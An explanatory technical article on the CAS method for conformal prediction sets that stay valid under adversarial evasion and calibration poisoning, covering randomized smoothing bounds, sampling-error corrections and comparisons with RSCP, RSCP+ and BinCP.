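# Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets: the CAS method of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (ICML 2024)

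## Prediction sets, attacks on them, and the first certified defence

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label at a rate the user chooses. The guarantee applies to data that nobody has tampered with, and small deliberate changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, can break it. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) introduced CAS (CDF-Aware Sets, where CDF stands for cumulative distribution function), which keeps the guarantee when an attacker alters test inputs or calibration data within a stated limit. CAS builds on an earlier defence, RSCP, and produces smaller sets.

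### From scores to sets

An image classifier usually ends in a softmax step, which gives every label a positive number so that the numbers sum to one. They look like probabilities, but a label with a softmax value of 0.95 may be right much less than 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the version that matters here, corrects for this from outside, without retraining the model or looking inside it:

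1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute a conformity score s(x, y) for each example and its true label. Higher means that the label fits the input better.
3. Take the α-quantile of the n scores as the threshold q, where 1−α is the desired coverage (the probability that the set contains the true label). For a finite sample, this means the score in position α(n+1), rounded down, counting from the lowest.
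4. For a new input, score every possible label and return all labels at or above q.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples with scores 0.15, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.96, and the target is 80% coverage. Then α(n+1) is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.35. If the model scores a new picture 0.50 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.12 for "fox", the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

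The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a weaker condition. If the condition holds, the new example's true-label score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list of scores. It falls below 0.35 only if it takes one of the lowest two places, so the set contains the true label at least 80% of the time. Even a poor model or a random score gives valid sets, but they are large and uninformative, so researchers compare methods by average set size and call smaller sets more efficient.

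The 80% is an average over inputs and over draws of the calibration set, so it is not guaranteed for each picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that coverage varies with the calibration set, following a Beta distribution. With an 80% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 12 percentage points for nine calibration examples and a little over one point for 999.

Two scores recur in this literature. Threshold prediction sets (TPS) use the softmax value itself, as in the example. TPS tends to cover easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) address this by adding up the softmax values of all labels that the model ranks above y, then adding a random fraction u of y's own value to break ties, and taking the negative of the total. In the example, with u = 0.5, "cat" scores −0.25, "dog" −0.69 and "fox" −0.94. APS often gives larger sets, because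 it aims for more even coverage across easy and hard cases. (Several of the papers below work with non-conformity scores, where lower is better, and call TPS "HPS". The two conventions are equivalent, and the account here keeps to conformity scores.)

### Two ways to attack coverage

An evasion attack changes the test input to push the true label out of the set. Suppose the true label of the picture above is "dog". A perturbation that lowers "dog" from 0.38 to 0.30 and raises "cat" to 0.58 leaves only "cat" in the set. The attacker altered the test example but not the calibration examples, so the ten scores are no longer exchangeable and the argument for 80% coverage no longer holds.

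Poisoning, in the sense used for CAS, changes the calibration set instead. If an attacker alters the example that scored 0.15 so that it scores 0.60, the second-lowest score becomes 0.48. The threshold rises with it, and "dog" drops out of the set even though the picture is unchanged. This sense of poisoning excludes corrupting the model's training data, which could make the model worse and the sets larger but would not break the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee holds for any model.

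In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how much evasion attacks can reduce coverage. They set a 90% coverage target on three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1000 classes. They then attacked each test image with projected gradient descent, which follows the model's gradients to find a damaging change of limited size. With the TPS score, coverage fell to 27.27% on CIFAR-10, 29.24% on CIFAR-100 and 38.02% on ImageNet.

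Any defence needs a limit on what the attacker may do, called the threat model. Without one, an attacker could replace the whole image and defeat every method except returning all labels. For continuous data such as images, the limit is usually an l2 ball, meaning the altered input x̃ must lie within Euclidean distance r of the clean input x. For binary data, such as a record of which words a document contains, the attacker may turn at most r_d ones into zeros and at most r_a zeros into ones. The two counts are separate because such data are mostly zeros, so adding a one and deleting a one are not comparable changes.

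The defender sees only x̃ and has to work out which x could have produced it. With an l2 ball this is easy, because x lies within r of x̃ whenever x̃ lies within r of x. With bit flips, the limits on additions and deletions must be swapped, because undoing a deletion takes an addition and vice versa. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) later formalised this swap as the "inverted ball". In both cases the goal is robust coverage, meaning that the set built from any permitted x̃ still contains the true label with probability at least 1−α.

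### Why averaging over noise limits the damage

If the defender knew how far an attack could move a score, they could simply adjust each label's score by that amount in the label's favour. For neural networks, this amount is not known in general. A tiny change to the input can change the scores sharply, and computing the worst case exactly is intractable for large models.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the score. It replaces s(x, y) with the smooth score, the average of s(x+δ, y) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this kind of noise gives classifiers provable robustness within an l2 ball. Intuitively, the noisy copies of x and x̃ form two clouds that overlap heavily when r is small compared with σ. Both smooth scores then average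 the same function over nearly the same points, so they cannot differ by much, however erratic the function is.

The size of the difference has an exact worst case. Let the base score lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the smooth score at x. Consider every function with values between 0 and 1 whose noisy average at x is p, and ask which has the largest average at x̃. It should take the value 1 where noise centred on x̃ is most likely relative to noise centred on x, and 0 elsewhere. For Gaussian noise that region is a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. The requirement that the average at x be p fixes where the boundary lies. Moving the centre of the noise a distance r towards it then gives

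smooth score at x̃ ≤ Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φσ is the CDF of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Replacing +r with −r gives the lower bound. The formula needs no knowledge of the model beyond p, and it cannot be improved without further information, since the half-space function attains it. It is still the standard Gaussian bound: Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use it as the starting point for cheaper certificates.

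### RSCP

Gendler and her or his co-authors would have needed only one more step, and they took it in the same 2022 paper.

Gendler and colleagues combined the smoothing bound with conformal prediction and called the result randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP. They apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse CDF of the standard normal distribution, to each smooth score. The curved bound becomes a constant on this scale, so an attack of size r can move a score by at most r/σ. RSCP therefore computes the threshold from clean calibration data as usual and lowers it by r/σ.

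The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1−α, the true label's score on the clean input is at or above the original threshold. When it is, the score on the altered input is at most r/σ lower, so it is still at or above the lowered threshold. The prediction set contains the same labels if the original threshold is kept and compared with Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(p) + r), where p is now the smooth score of the observed input.

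We can treat the numbers in the dog example as smooth scores, with r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, so that r/σ = 0.5. On the attacked picture, "dog" has a score of 0.30 and an upper bound of 0.49, which is above the threshold of 0.35, so the true label returns to the set. "Fox" has a score of 0.12 and an upper bound of 0.25, so it stays out. Using the upper bounds is equivalent to lowering the threshold on the smooth scores from 0.35 to about 0.19. The drawback is that labels scoring between 0.19 and 0.35 now also enter the set on every picture, attacked or not.

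In the experiments, RSCP kept coverage slightly above 90% on all three datasets against an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. Much of this coverage came from smoothing alone. With a classifier trained on noisy images and the TPS score, smoothing gave coverage of 86.78%, 87.10% and 88.12% with the threshold unchanged. Lowering the threshold adds the last few points and, more importantly, makes the coverage guarantee provable. A larger σ reduces the shift but also blurs the images and lowers accuracy. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well.

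Zargarbashi and colleagues name four limitations of RSCP. It uses only the mean of the noisy scores and ignores the rest of their distribution, which makes the bound looser than necessary. It covers evasion but not poisoning. It handles l2 changes to continuous data, which leaves out discrete and sparse data such as graphs. It also makes no finite-sample correction to account for the error in estimating a smooth score from a limited number of noise samples. Gendler and colleagues had left a bound on this error to future work.

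### The repair, and what it cost

The missing correction matters because the RSCP proof concerns the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. In practice, the software averages over a few hundred random draws (256 for the CIFAR datasets). Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is therefore invalid for the procedure as people run it, even though it had held up in experiments. There is no easy fix, because the threshold depends on every calibration score at once. If each of 10,000 scores has an error bound that holds with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the probability that all the bounds hold together is only about 0.000045.

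Their repaired version, RSCP+, uses the average over random draws as the conformity score itself. Every example gets fresh noise from the same distribution, so these scores remain exchangeable and calibration needs no correction. Sampling error matters only when comparing the clean test input with the altered one, and RSCP+ adds a margin on each side of that comparison to account for it.

With 256 draws and Yan and colleagues' settings, each margin is about 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the dog example, this lowers the effective threshold from 0.19 to just below zero, so every label enters the set. In their experiments, RSCP+ on its own also returned every label, all 10 on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1000 on ImageNet, so the sets were certain to contain the true label but gave the user no information.

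Yan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, Post-Training Transformation (PTT), spreads out the scores near the threshold, because lowering a threshold enlarges the prediction sets most when many scores lie close to it. PTT replaces each base score with its rank among 500 held-out examples, then passes the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. This preserves the order of the scores, so ordinary conformal sets would not change, but lowering the threshold by a fixed amount now adds fewer labels. Yan and colleagues also constructed a case in which PTT makes the sets slightly larger, though they saw no such failure on real data.

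Robust Conformal Training (RCT) changes the model instead. It splits each training batch into a mock calibration set and a mock test set, runs a differentiable imitation of RSCP on them, and penalises large prediction sets. The experiments retrained only the network's last layer.

Average set sizes under RSCP+, at a 90% target, were as follows. The radius is 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet.

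| Dataset and score | RSCP+ alone | With PTT | With PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TPS | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-100, TPS | 100 | 26.06 | 18.30 |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 100 | 21.96 | 20.01 |
| ImageNet, TPS | 1000 | 1000 | not run |
| ImageNet, APS | 1000 | 94.66 | not run |

The headline reductions in set size are up to 4.36× on CIFAR-10, 5.46× on CIFAR-100 and 16.9× on ImageNet. The baseline in all three comparisons returns every label, so the reductions reflect avoiding useless sets more than improving on a working method. PTT alone accounts for the CIFAR-10 figure, and retraining helps only on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure, an average of 59.12 labels with TPS, required both PTT and a tighter statistical inequality for the sampling error. Even that result was unstable, with a standard deviation of 135.87 over 50 random splits of the data,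 because the method still sometimes returned all 1000 labels.

Both remedies change the scores that go into the smoothing bound but not the bound itself, which still uses only the mean of the noisy scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that a bound using the whole distribution of those scores could improve these methods directly.

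## Bounding a score by its whole distribution

A robust prediction set needs an upper bound on the smooth score that each label had before any attack. RSCP computes this bound from the mean of the noisy scores, while CAS uses their whole distribution. The same coverage proof applies to both methods because it holds for any valid bound. For now, we assume that the defender knows every smooth score and the distribution of its noisy scores exactly.

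### Why an upper bound is enough

Write ŝ(x, y) for the smooth score of label y at input x. Let U(x, y) be any number at least as large as the smooth score of y at every point in the ball around x. The threshold q is the usual α-quantile of the smooth scores on clean calibration data. Proposition 3.1 of Zargarbashi and colleagues concerns the set of all labels with U(x̃, y) ≥ q, where x̃ is the input the defender observes. It states that this set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. The proof has three steps:

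1. The attacker moved x to x̃ within the permitted limit, so x lies in the ball around x̃. Therefore U(x̃, y) ≥ ŝ(x, y) for every label y.
2. If the ordinary set for the clean input contains y, then ŝ(x, y) ≥ q. It follows that U(x̃, y) ≥ q, so the robust set for x̃ contains y too.
3. The robust set for the attacked input therefore contains the whole ordinary set for the clean one. Smoothing treats all examples alike and leaves them exchangeable, so the ordinary set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α, and the larger set does so at least as often.

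The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose x̃. It holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label, and also when the input has not been perturbed.

The defender centres the ball on x̃ and does not need to find x. For binary data, this again means swapping the limits on additions and deletions. If an attacker may delete three words from a document and add one, U must allow for three additions and one deletion. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that this swap does not matter in certificates for ordinary classifiers, since those establish only that the prediction does not change.

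### From the mean to the distribution

The mean bound allows for a worst case in which the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, but real scores may look nothing like that. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme example of a classifier that scores its top class 0.55 on every noisy copy of an input. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere, and no attack can change its average. Yet with σ = 0.25, the mean bound cannot guarantee an average above 0.5 once the attack is larger than about 0.03.

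To certify that a classifier's confidence stays above a chosen level, Kumar and colleagues derived a bound that uses the CDF of the scores. CAS applies the same bound to conformity scores. It divides the score range at thresholds 0 = b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m = 1, and p_j is the probability that the noisy score at the observed input is at or below b_j.

Whether a noisy score is at or below b_j is a yes-or-no question, so it defines a function with values 0 and 1 whose noisy average is p_j. The Gaussian bound for averages therefore applies to it. At any point within distance r, the probability of a score at or below b_j is at least

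Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(p_j) − r).

These probabilities then have to yield a bound on the mean. Count every score as if it lay at the upper end of its bin, which can only overstate the mean. Writing F(b_j) for the probability of a score at or below b_j, and regrouping the terms, gives

mean ≤ 1 − Σ F(b_j) · (b_{j+1} − b_j), with j running from 2 to m−1.

In other words, start from the highest possible score and subtract the width of each bin in proportion to the share of scores that lie below it. F enters with a minus sign, so a lower bound on each F(b_j) gives an upper bound on the mean:

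U_CDF = 1 − Σ Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(p_j) − r) · (b_{j+1} − b_j).

The bound adds up a separate worst case for each cut, and a single function attains all of them at once. The worst case for each cut is again a half-space, and these half-spaces are nested, so together they form a staircase that rises in the direction of the attack. This makes the bound the tightest possible without further information about the score. The direction of the attack doesn't matter because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so one calculation covers the whole ball.

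### When the distribution helps

This example compares two labels whose smooth scores are both 0.5, using σ = 0.25, r = 0.125 and cuts at 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The first label has a narrow score, which always lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and is below 0.5 half the time. The second has an all-or-nothing score, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean bound is Φ(0.5) = 0.691 for both, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The table shows the CDF bound. Each "after" figure is the smallest share of scores that can remain at or below the cut.

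| Cut | Width to next cut | Narrow score: before, after | All-or-nothing score: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.309 | 0.5, 0.309 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.309 |
| CDF bound | | 0.569 | 0.815 |

For the narrow score, the CAS bound is 1 − 0.309 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.569. If the threshold is 0.6, RSCP must include the label because its bound is 0.691, while CAS can leave it out. The CAS bound is lower because no noisy score exceeds 0.6 at the observed input, which rules out the scores of 1 in the mean bound's worst case.

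For the all-or-nothing score, the CDF bound is 0.815, which is worse than the mean bound of 0.691. The mean bound is already tight because its worst case has the same distribution as this score, while the CDF formula counts every 0 as 0.4, the top of its bin. With a threshold of 0.75, CAS would include the label and RSCP would not. Finer cuts near 0 reduce the gap. For example, one extra cut at 0.01 lowers the CDF bound to 0.695.

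With arbitrarily fine cuts, the CDF bound is never looser than the mean bound, because a distribution determines its mean. With finitely many cuts it can be looser, because rounding up raises the bound even without an attack. At r = 0, for example, the formula gives the narrow score a bound of 0.55, although its mean is 0.5. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the CDF bound as tighter "in practice", by an amount that depends on the distribution. They add that imposing the mean and CDF constraints together would give a provably tighter bound, but CAS uses only the CDF constraints. Simply taking the smaller of the two bounds for each label would also be valid, and it would guarantee a result no worse than RSCP's.

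### Binary data and graphs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for binary data such as the links in a network. Flipping bits at random is the obvious substitute, but using the same probability for every bit destroys sparse data, even if that probability is small. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes and about six links per node, where a flip probability of 1% would add around 28 random links to each node.

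Sparse smoothing flips 0s with probability p₀ and 1s with a separate probability p₁, so the noise can be strong enough to give useful bounds without filling the data with spurious 1s. For Cora-ML, Zargarbashi and colleagues trained their model with a 1% chance of adding each absent node feature and a 60% chance of deleting each present one.

There is no simple formula like the Gaussian one, but the worst case is still easy to compute. Suppose x and x̃ differ by r_a additions and r_d deletions. The noise treats all other positions identically for both inputs, so only these r_a + r_d positions matter. Take any noisy copy, and let q be the number of these positions where it differs from x. The probability of getting that copy from x, divided by the probability of getting it from x̃, is

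[p₀ / (1−p₁)]^(q−r_d) × [p₁ / (1−p₀)]^(q−r_a).

The ratio depends only on q, which runs from 0 to r_a + r_d. The possible noisy copies therefore fall into r_a + r_d + 1 regions of constant likelihood ratio, regardless of input size. Bojchevski and colleagues note that in earlier methods the number of regions grew with the square of the input size, so the links of a graph with n nodes could have up to n⁴ regions.

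The worst-case function needs only one value per region, so finding it is a small linear program. The solution maximises the average at x̃ while keeping the average at x fixed. It assigns the value 1 to regions in decreasing order of their probability from x̃ relative to their probability from x, until the average at x reaches its fixed value. The last region may get a value between 0 and 1.

For example, if the attacker can delete at most one word from a document, the defender has to bound the score of a clean document with one more word than the observed one. Noisy copies fall into two regions, those with the extra word and those without it. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.6, noise inserts the word into the observed document 1% of the time and keeps it in the clean document 40% of the time.

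If a label's smooth score is 0.5 at the observed document, the worst-case function assigns 1 to every copy with the word. These copies account for 0.01 of the observed average and contribute 0.40 to the clean one. Copies without the word account for the remaining 0.49 of the observed average and contribute 0.297 to the clean one, so the mean bound is 0.697.

Without the swap, the guarantee can fail, as the same example shows. Suppose the score is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.01 at the observed document and 0.40 at the clean one. A defender who allowed for one deletion from the observed document, instead of one addition to it, would get an upper bound of 0.0165, far below the clean document's average.

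Bojchevski and colleagues built this method to certify a classifier's majority vote. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended it to the CDF by solving one small linear program per cut. The programs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel, and computing the whole bound takes at most a few milliseconds. For the narrow score in the document example, the only uncertain cut is 0.5, where the share of scores at or below it can fall from 0.5 to 0.303. The CDF bound is 1 − 0.0303 − 0.4 = 0.570, while the mean bound is 0.697.

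Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski introduce this discrete CDF bound and suggest that it could also certify graph networks that predict numbers instead of classes. The Gaussian formula is Kumar and colleagues' result in different notation, and CAS adds its use in conformal prediction.

### Lowering the threshold instead

Raising the scores at test time requires a bound for every label of every new input, or 1,000 bounds per image on ImageNet. Proposition 5.1 allows the bounds to be computed during calibration instead. For each clean calibration example, the method computes a lower bound L(x_i, y_i) on the true label's smooth score over the ball around x_i. The α-quantile of these lower bounds becomes the new threshold, q_low. At test time, the method returns every label with ŝ(x̃, y) ≥ q_low, with no further adjustment.

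The defender cannot compute L(x, y), the lower bound for the clean version of the test input and its true label, but the proof can still use it. This bound is exchangeable with the calibration lower bounds because the same rule produces all of them from clean examples, so it is at least q_low with probability at least 1−α. No permitted attack can push ŝ(x̃, y) below L(x, y), so the true label enters the set with probability at least 1−α. Here the ball keeps the attacker's original limits on additions and deletions because it starts from a clean input.

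The CDF version of L counts each score as the lower end of its bin and assumes that the attack moves as many scores as possible downwards:

L_CDF = b_{m−1} − Σ Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(p_j) + r) · (b_j − b_{j−1}), with j again running from 2 to m−1.

For the narrow score this gives 0.431, while the mean bound gives 0.309.

With the Gaussian mean bound, as in RSCP, both variants return the same sets because the bound preserves the order of the scores. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later proved the same equivalence for scores that measure only how often the noisy score reaches a single fixed threshold. The equivalence can fail for CAS because two labels with the same smooth score may have different distributions, which can give them different bounds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the calibration-time variant of CAS gave the smaller sets.

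It is also faster. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both variants on CIFAR-10 with 204 calibration images and 100 test images:

| Variant | Calibration | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time bounds | 0.15 s | 2.93 s | 3.08 s |
| Calibration-time bounds | 0.79 s | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |

The test-time variant needs 1,000 bounds here, one for each of ten labels on 100 images, and the calibration-time variant needs 204. The calibration-time variant's advantage grows with the number of test images, because calibration happens only once. Each additional image takes about 29 milliseconds with the test-time variant and 1.5 with the calibration-time variant. These times cannot include running the neural network, since 10,000 noisy copies of each of 100 images would mean a million runs in 0.15 seconds. Both variants need additional time for those runs.

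### A coverage figure for ordinary sets

The second part of Proposition 5.1 is meant to show how far coverage could fall if users kept the ordinary threshold q and did nothing about attacks. If q is the β-quantile of the calibration lower bounds, then according to the proposition, ordinary sets on smooth scores keep coverage of at least 1−β under attack.

The nine calibration scores in the earlier example can serve as smooth scores here, with the threshold at 0.35 and r/σ = 0.5. Under the mean bound, an attack could leave the three lowest scores, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.48, below the threshold. The fourth, 0.55, has a lower bound of 0.354, so it stays above. The threshold therefore ranks fourth out of ten, which makes β 0.4 and the claimed worst-case coverage 60%.

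This claim does not hold as stated. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found that its proof uses a quantile lemma that requires a level fixed in advance, whereas β depends on the calibration data. The coverage in the claim is a single number, an average over all possible calibration sets. Another nine examples might give 70%, and if the average is 65%, that guarantee is false. The error comes from a theorem in Gendler and colleagues' RSCP paper that Proposition 5.1 generalises. It does not affect the robust sets in the first part of the proposition, because the user chooses α before seeing any data.

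Massena and colleagues correct the figure using a separate evaluation set. After calibration fixes the threshold, they count the evaluation examples whose true-label lower bound still meets it. Each example is an independent trial with the same chance of success, so a standard binomial confidence limit turns the count into a lower bound on coverage under attack. Their theorem also gives an upper bound, and both bounds hold for all attack sizes at once with a chosen confidence. The result applies to the particular calibration set in use, which is usually what a user wants to know about. However, the method needs extra labelled data (5,000 images in their CIFAR-10 experiment), and the examples must be independent, not merely exchangeable.

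### An average guarantee with no upper limit

Like ordinary coverage, robust coverage is marginal, meaning it holds only on average. A 90% guarantee allows 99% coverage for common kinds of input and much lower coverage for a rare kind. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that such differences can be unfair to some groups, and that nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

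CAS also guarantees only a lower limit on coverage, so its sets may cover the true label far more often than the user asked. Ordinary conformal prediction with continuous scores has an upper limit too, 1−α + 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With an 80% target and 999 calibration examples, average coverage therefore lies between 80% and 80.1%. The upper limit relies on exchangeability, which an attacker can break by changing each input differently. An attacker could make the CAS sets larger and less useful without violating the guarantee.

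## Sampling error, measured set sizes and cheaper successors

The previous section treated every smooth score, and every share of noisy scores below a cut, as known exactly. The defender must actually estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. If the estimates err in the wrong direction, the set can miss the true label. A valid method therefore has to add a margin, and the size of that margin largely determines whether the sets are useful.

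### Splitting the error budget

CAS corrects for sampling in its calibration-time variant, which lowers the threshold instead of raising the test scores. The user chooses η, the total probability that the sampling margins may fail. Proposition 6.1 of Zargarbashi and colleagues spends half of η on the n calibration examples and half on the K possible labels of the test input:

1. For each calibration example, compute a lower bound on the true label's score that holds with probability at least 1 − η/(2n).
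2. Use the (α−η)-quantile of these lower bounds as the threshold.
3. For each label of the test input, compute an upper estimate of its smooth score that holds with probability at least 1 − η/(2K). Return the labels whose estimates reach the threshold.

The calibration margins and the test margins each fail with probability at most η/2, and conformal prediction itself fails with probability at most α−η. These add up to α, so coverage is at least 1−α. For a 90% target with η = 0.01, CAS therefore calibrates for 91%. With 150 calibration examples, this moves the threshold from the 15th-lowest bound to the 13th-lowest. Dividing the test margins' η/2 among all K labels is more cautious than necessary, because coverage depends only on the true label's estimate and the noise doesn't affect which label is true.

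The calibration margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, a CDF estimated from m samples differs from the true one by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

at every value simultaneously. One margin therefore covers all the cuts in the CDF bound. With 150 calibration examples and η = 0.01, δ is η/300, or about 0.00003. CAS adds the margin to the share of scores below each cut and only then allows for the attack. The table shows the effect on the narrow score from the previous section, with r/σ = 0.5 and assuming that the sampled shares match the true ones.

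| Noisy samples per input | DKW margin | Lower bound on the narrow score |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.431 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.401 |
| 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.374 |
| 150 | 0.19 | 0.274 |

With 10,000 samples, the bound falls by 0.030, which is more than the margin for sampling error itself, because the attack magnifies the uncertainty. No sampled score lies below 0.4, but the margin allows for 2.3% of scores there, and an attack could raise that share to almost 7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

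For the test scores, CAS uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes into account the variance v of the sampled scores. The margin is

√(2v ln(4/δ) / m) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(m−1)).

With ten labels, 10,000 samples and noisy scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to about 0.006. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, would give 0.020.

### Why the place of the correction matters

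Yan and colleagues' RSCP+ leaves the threshold uncorrected and adds both of its margins at test time, one for the clean image and one for the altered image. The defender never sees the clean image and has no samples to estimate a variance from, so RSCP+ has to use the wider Hoeffding margin for it.

CAS could use the same scheme, but the DKW inequality gives loose upper bounds for unlikely labels. Consider a label whose noisy scores are all practically zero. A DKW margin of 0.023 allows 2.3% of its scores to be as high as 1, and accounting for an attack with r/σ = 0.5 raises the label's upper bound to about 0.07. The Hoeffding margin is then added. With calibration-time correction, the same label's test score rises only to about 0.002, because Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound when the variance is low. Most images have many such labels, so they strongly affect set size. Zargarbashi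 and colleagues found that calibration-time correction gave clearly smaller sets for CAS, while RSCP did equally well with either correction.

### The evasion experiments

The experiments covered two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the citation network Cora-ML, where the task is to classify papers. For the images, Zargarbashi and colleagues used ResNet-110 and ResNet-50 networks that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. For Cora-ML, they trained a two-layer graph convolutional network with 20 labelled nodes per class. They tested on 900 CIFAR-10 images, 400 ImageNet images and 2,480 Cora-ML nodes, although an appendix gives larger samples for both image datasets. Each input had 10,000 noisy copies. The calibration sets had only 100 to 150 examples, and the results are averages over 100 random draws of these sets.

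RSCP was the only baseline. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended it with the sparse-smoothing mean bound so that they could run it on Cora-ML.

CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP on all three datasets, at every radius and coverage target. The gap grew with the radius, doubling or even tripling at larger radii, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. On CIFAR-10, CAS gave smaller sets with both the TPS and APS scores. CAS also certified a larger radius "for free", meaning the largest radius at which robust sets are on average no bigger than ordinary ones. Empty sets can make the average size misleadingly small, but both methods returned at most a negligible number of them.

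Both methods covered clean images more often than the target, as expected of sets built for the worst case, but CAS overshot by less. The experiments tested coverage under attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) on CIFAR-10, using r = 0.125 and 40 steps per image. Coverage stayed above the target and the sets grew slightly. This is a weaker check than the attack Gendler and colleagues used, which specifically targets smoothed classifiers. In either case the guarantee rests on the proof, because the failure of one attack does not show that a better one would also fail.

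All of these comparisons leave out the correction for sampling error, because the original RSCP had none. Without it, the guarantee holds exactly only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the correction, using whichever of the two correction schemes worked better for each method. RSCP's sets grew quickly and approached all ten classes at large radii, while CAS's sets stayed small on average and varied less in size between images.

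### ImageNet and Cora-ML after correction

The CAS paper gives no corrected evasion results for ImageNet or Cora-ML. A year later, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran corrected CAS on ImageNet with 2,000 samples per image. At a 90% coverage target, it returned all 1,000 labels for every image, so they had to lower the target to 85% to make a comparison. More samples would shrink the sets, and the original paper used five times as many, but even 2,000 network runs per image require a lot of compute.

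Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suggest that the number of classes is the cause, since more classes leave a smaller share of the error budget for each. That can only be part of the explanation, because δ is inside a logarithm. Going from 10 labels to 1,000 raises ln(4/δ) only from 9.0 to 13.6 when η = 0.01. The low scores of many true labels probably matter more. The network misclassifies far more than one ImageNet image in ten, so a 90% target puts the threshold among true labels with very low scores. A DKW margin of about 0.05 then brings their lower bounds close to zero. The second term of Bernstein's formula gives every label, however unlikely, an upper estimate of at least 0.016, so every label enters the set once the threshold is below that value.

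The Cora-ML experiments have a different problem because they are transductive, meaning that the defender has the whole clean graph, including the test nodes, during training and calibration. The defender could therefore store the clean graph and ignore any later changes, which gives perfect robustness with no trade-off. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski take this objection from Gosch and colleagues (2023) and acknowledge that it applies to their own graph experiments. The results still show which method performs better with the same noise, but they are weak evidence of how well it would protect a real network.

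In a realistic setting, new nodes arrive after training and the attacker may already have altered them. Graph networks pass information between neighbours, so altered test nodes can also change the scores of calibration nodes. The defender then no longer has clean calibration scores. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave this case to future work.

### BinCP: counting instead of averaging

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski designed BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) to work with fewer samples. It records only whether each noisy score reaches a threshold τ. An ordinary BinCP set contains every label for which at least a fixed share of the noisy scores reach τ, and in most of their experiments this share was 60%. To choose τ, BinCP finds the highest level that at least 60% of the true label's noisy scores reach for each calibration image, then takes the α-quantile of those levels.

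To make the set robust, BinCP lowers the required share to the worst case that an attack could produce:

Φσ(Φσ⁻¹(0.6) − r).

When r/σ = 0.5, this is about 40%. The calculation depends only on the required share and the size of the attack, so one certificate works for every image and label, whereas CAS needs at least one for each calibration example.

Counting also makes the sampling error easier to control. The number of "yes" outcomes follows a binomial distribution, so BinCP can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based directly on that distribution and is usually tighter than the general inequalities. With 150 samples, 150 calibration images, ten labels and η = 0.01, the sampling margin lowers the required share from 60% to about 44%, and allowing for the attack lowers it to about 26%. If none of a label's 150 noisy scores reach τ, the upper limit on its true share is about 6%,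 below the required 26%, so the label is left out of the prediction set. Bernstein's inequality would put that limit at 17%.

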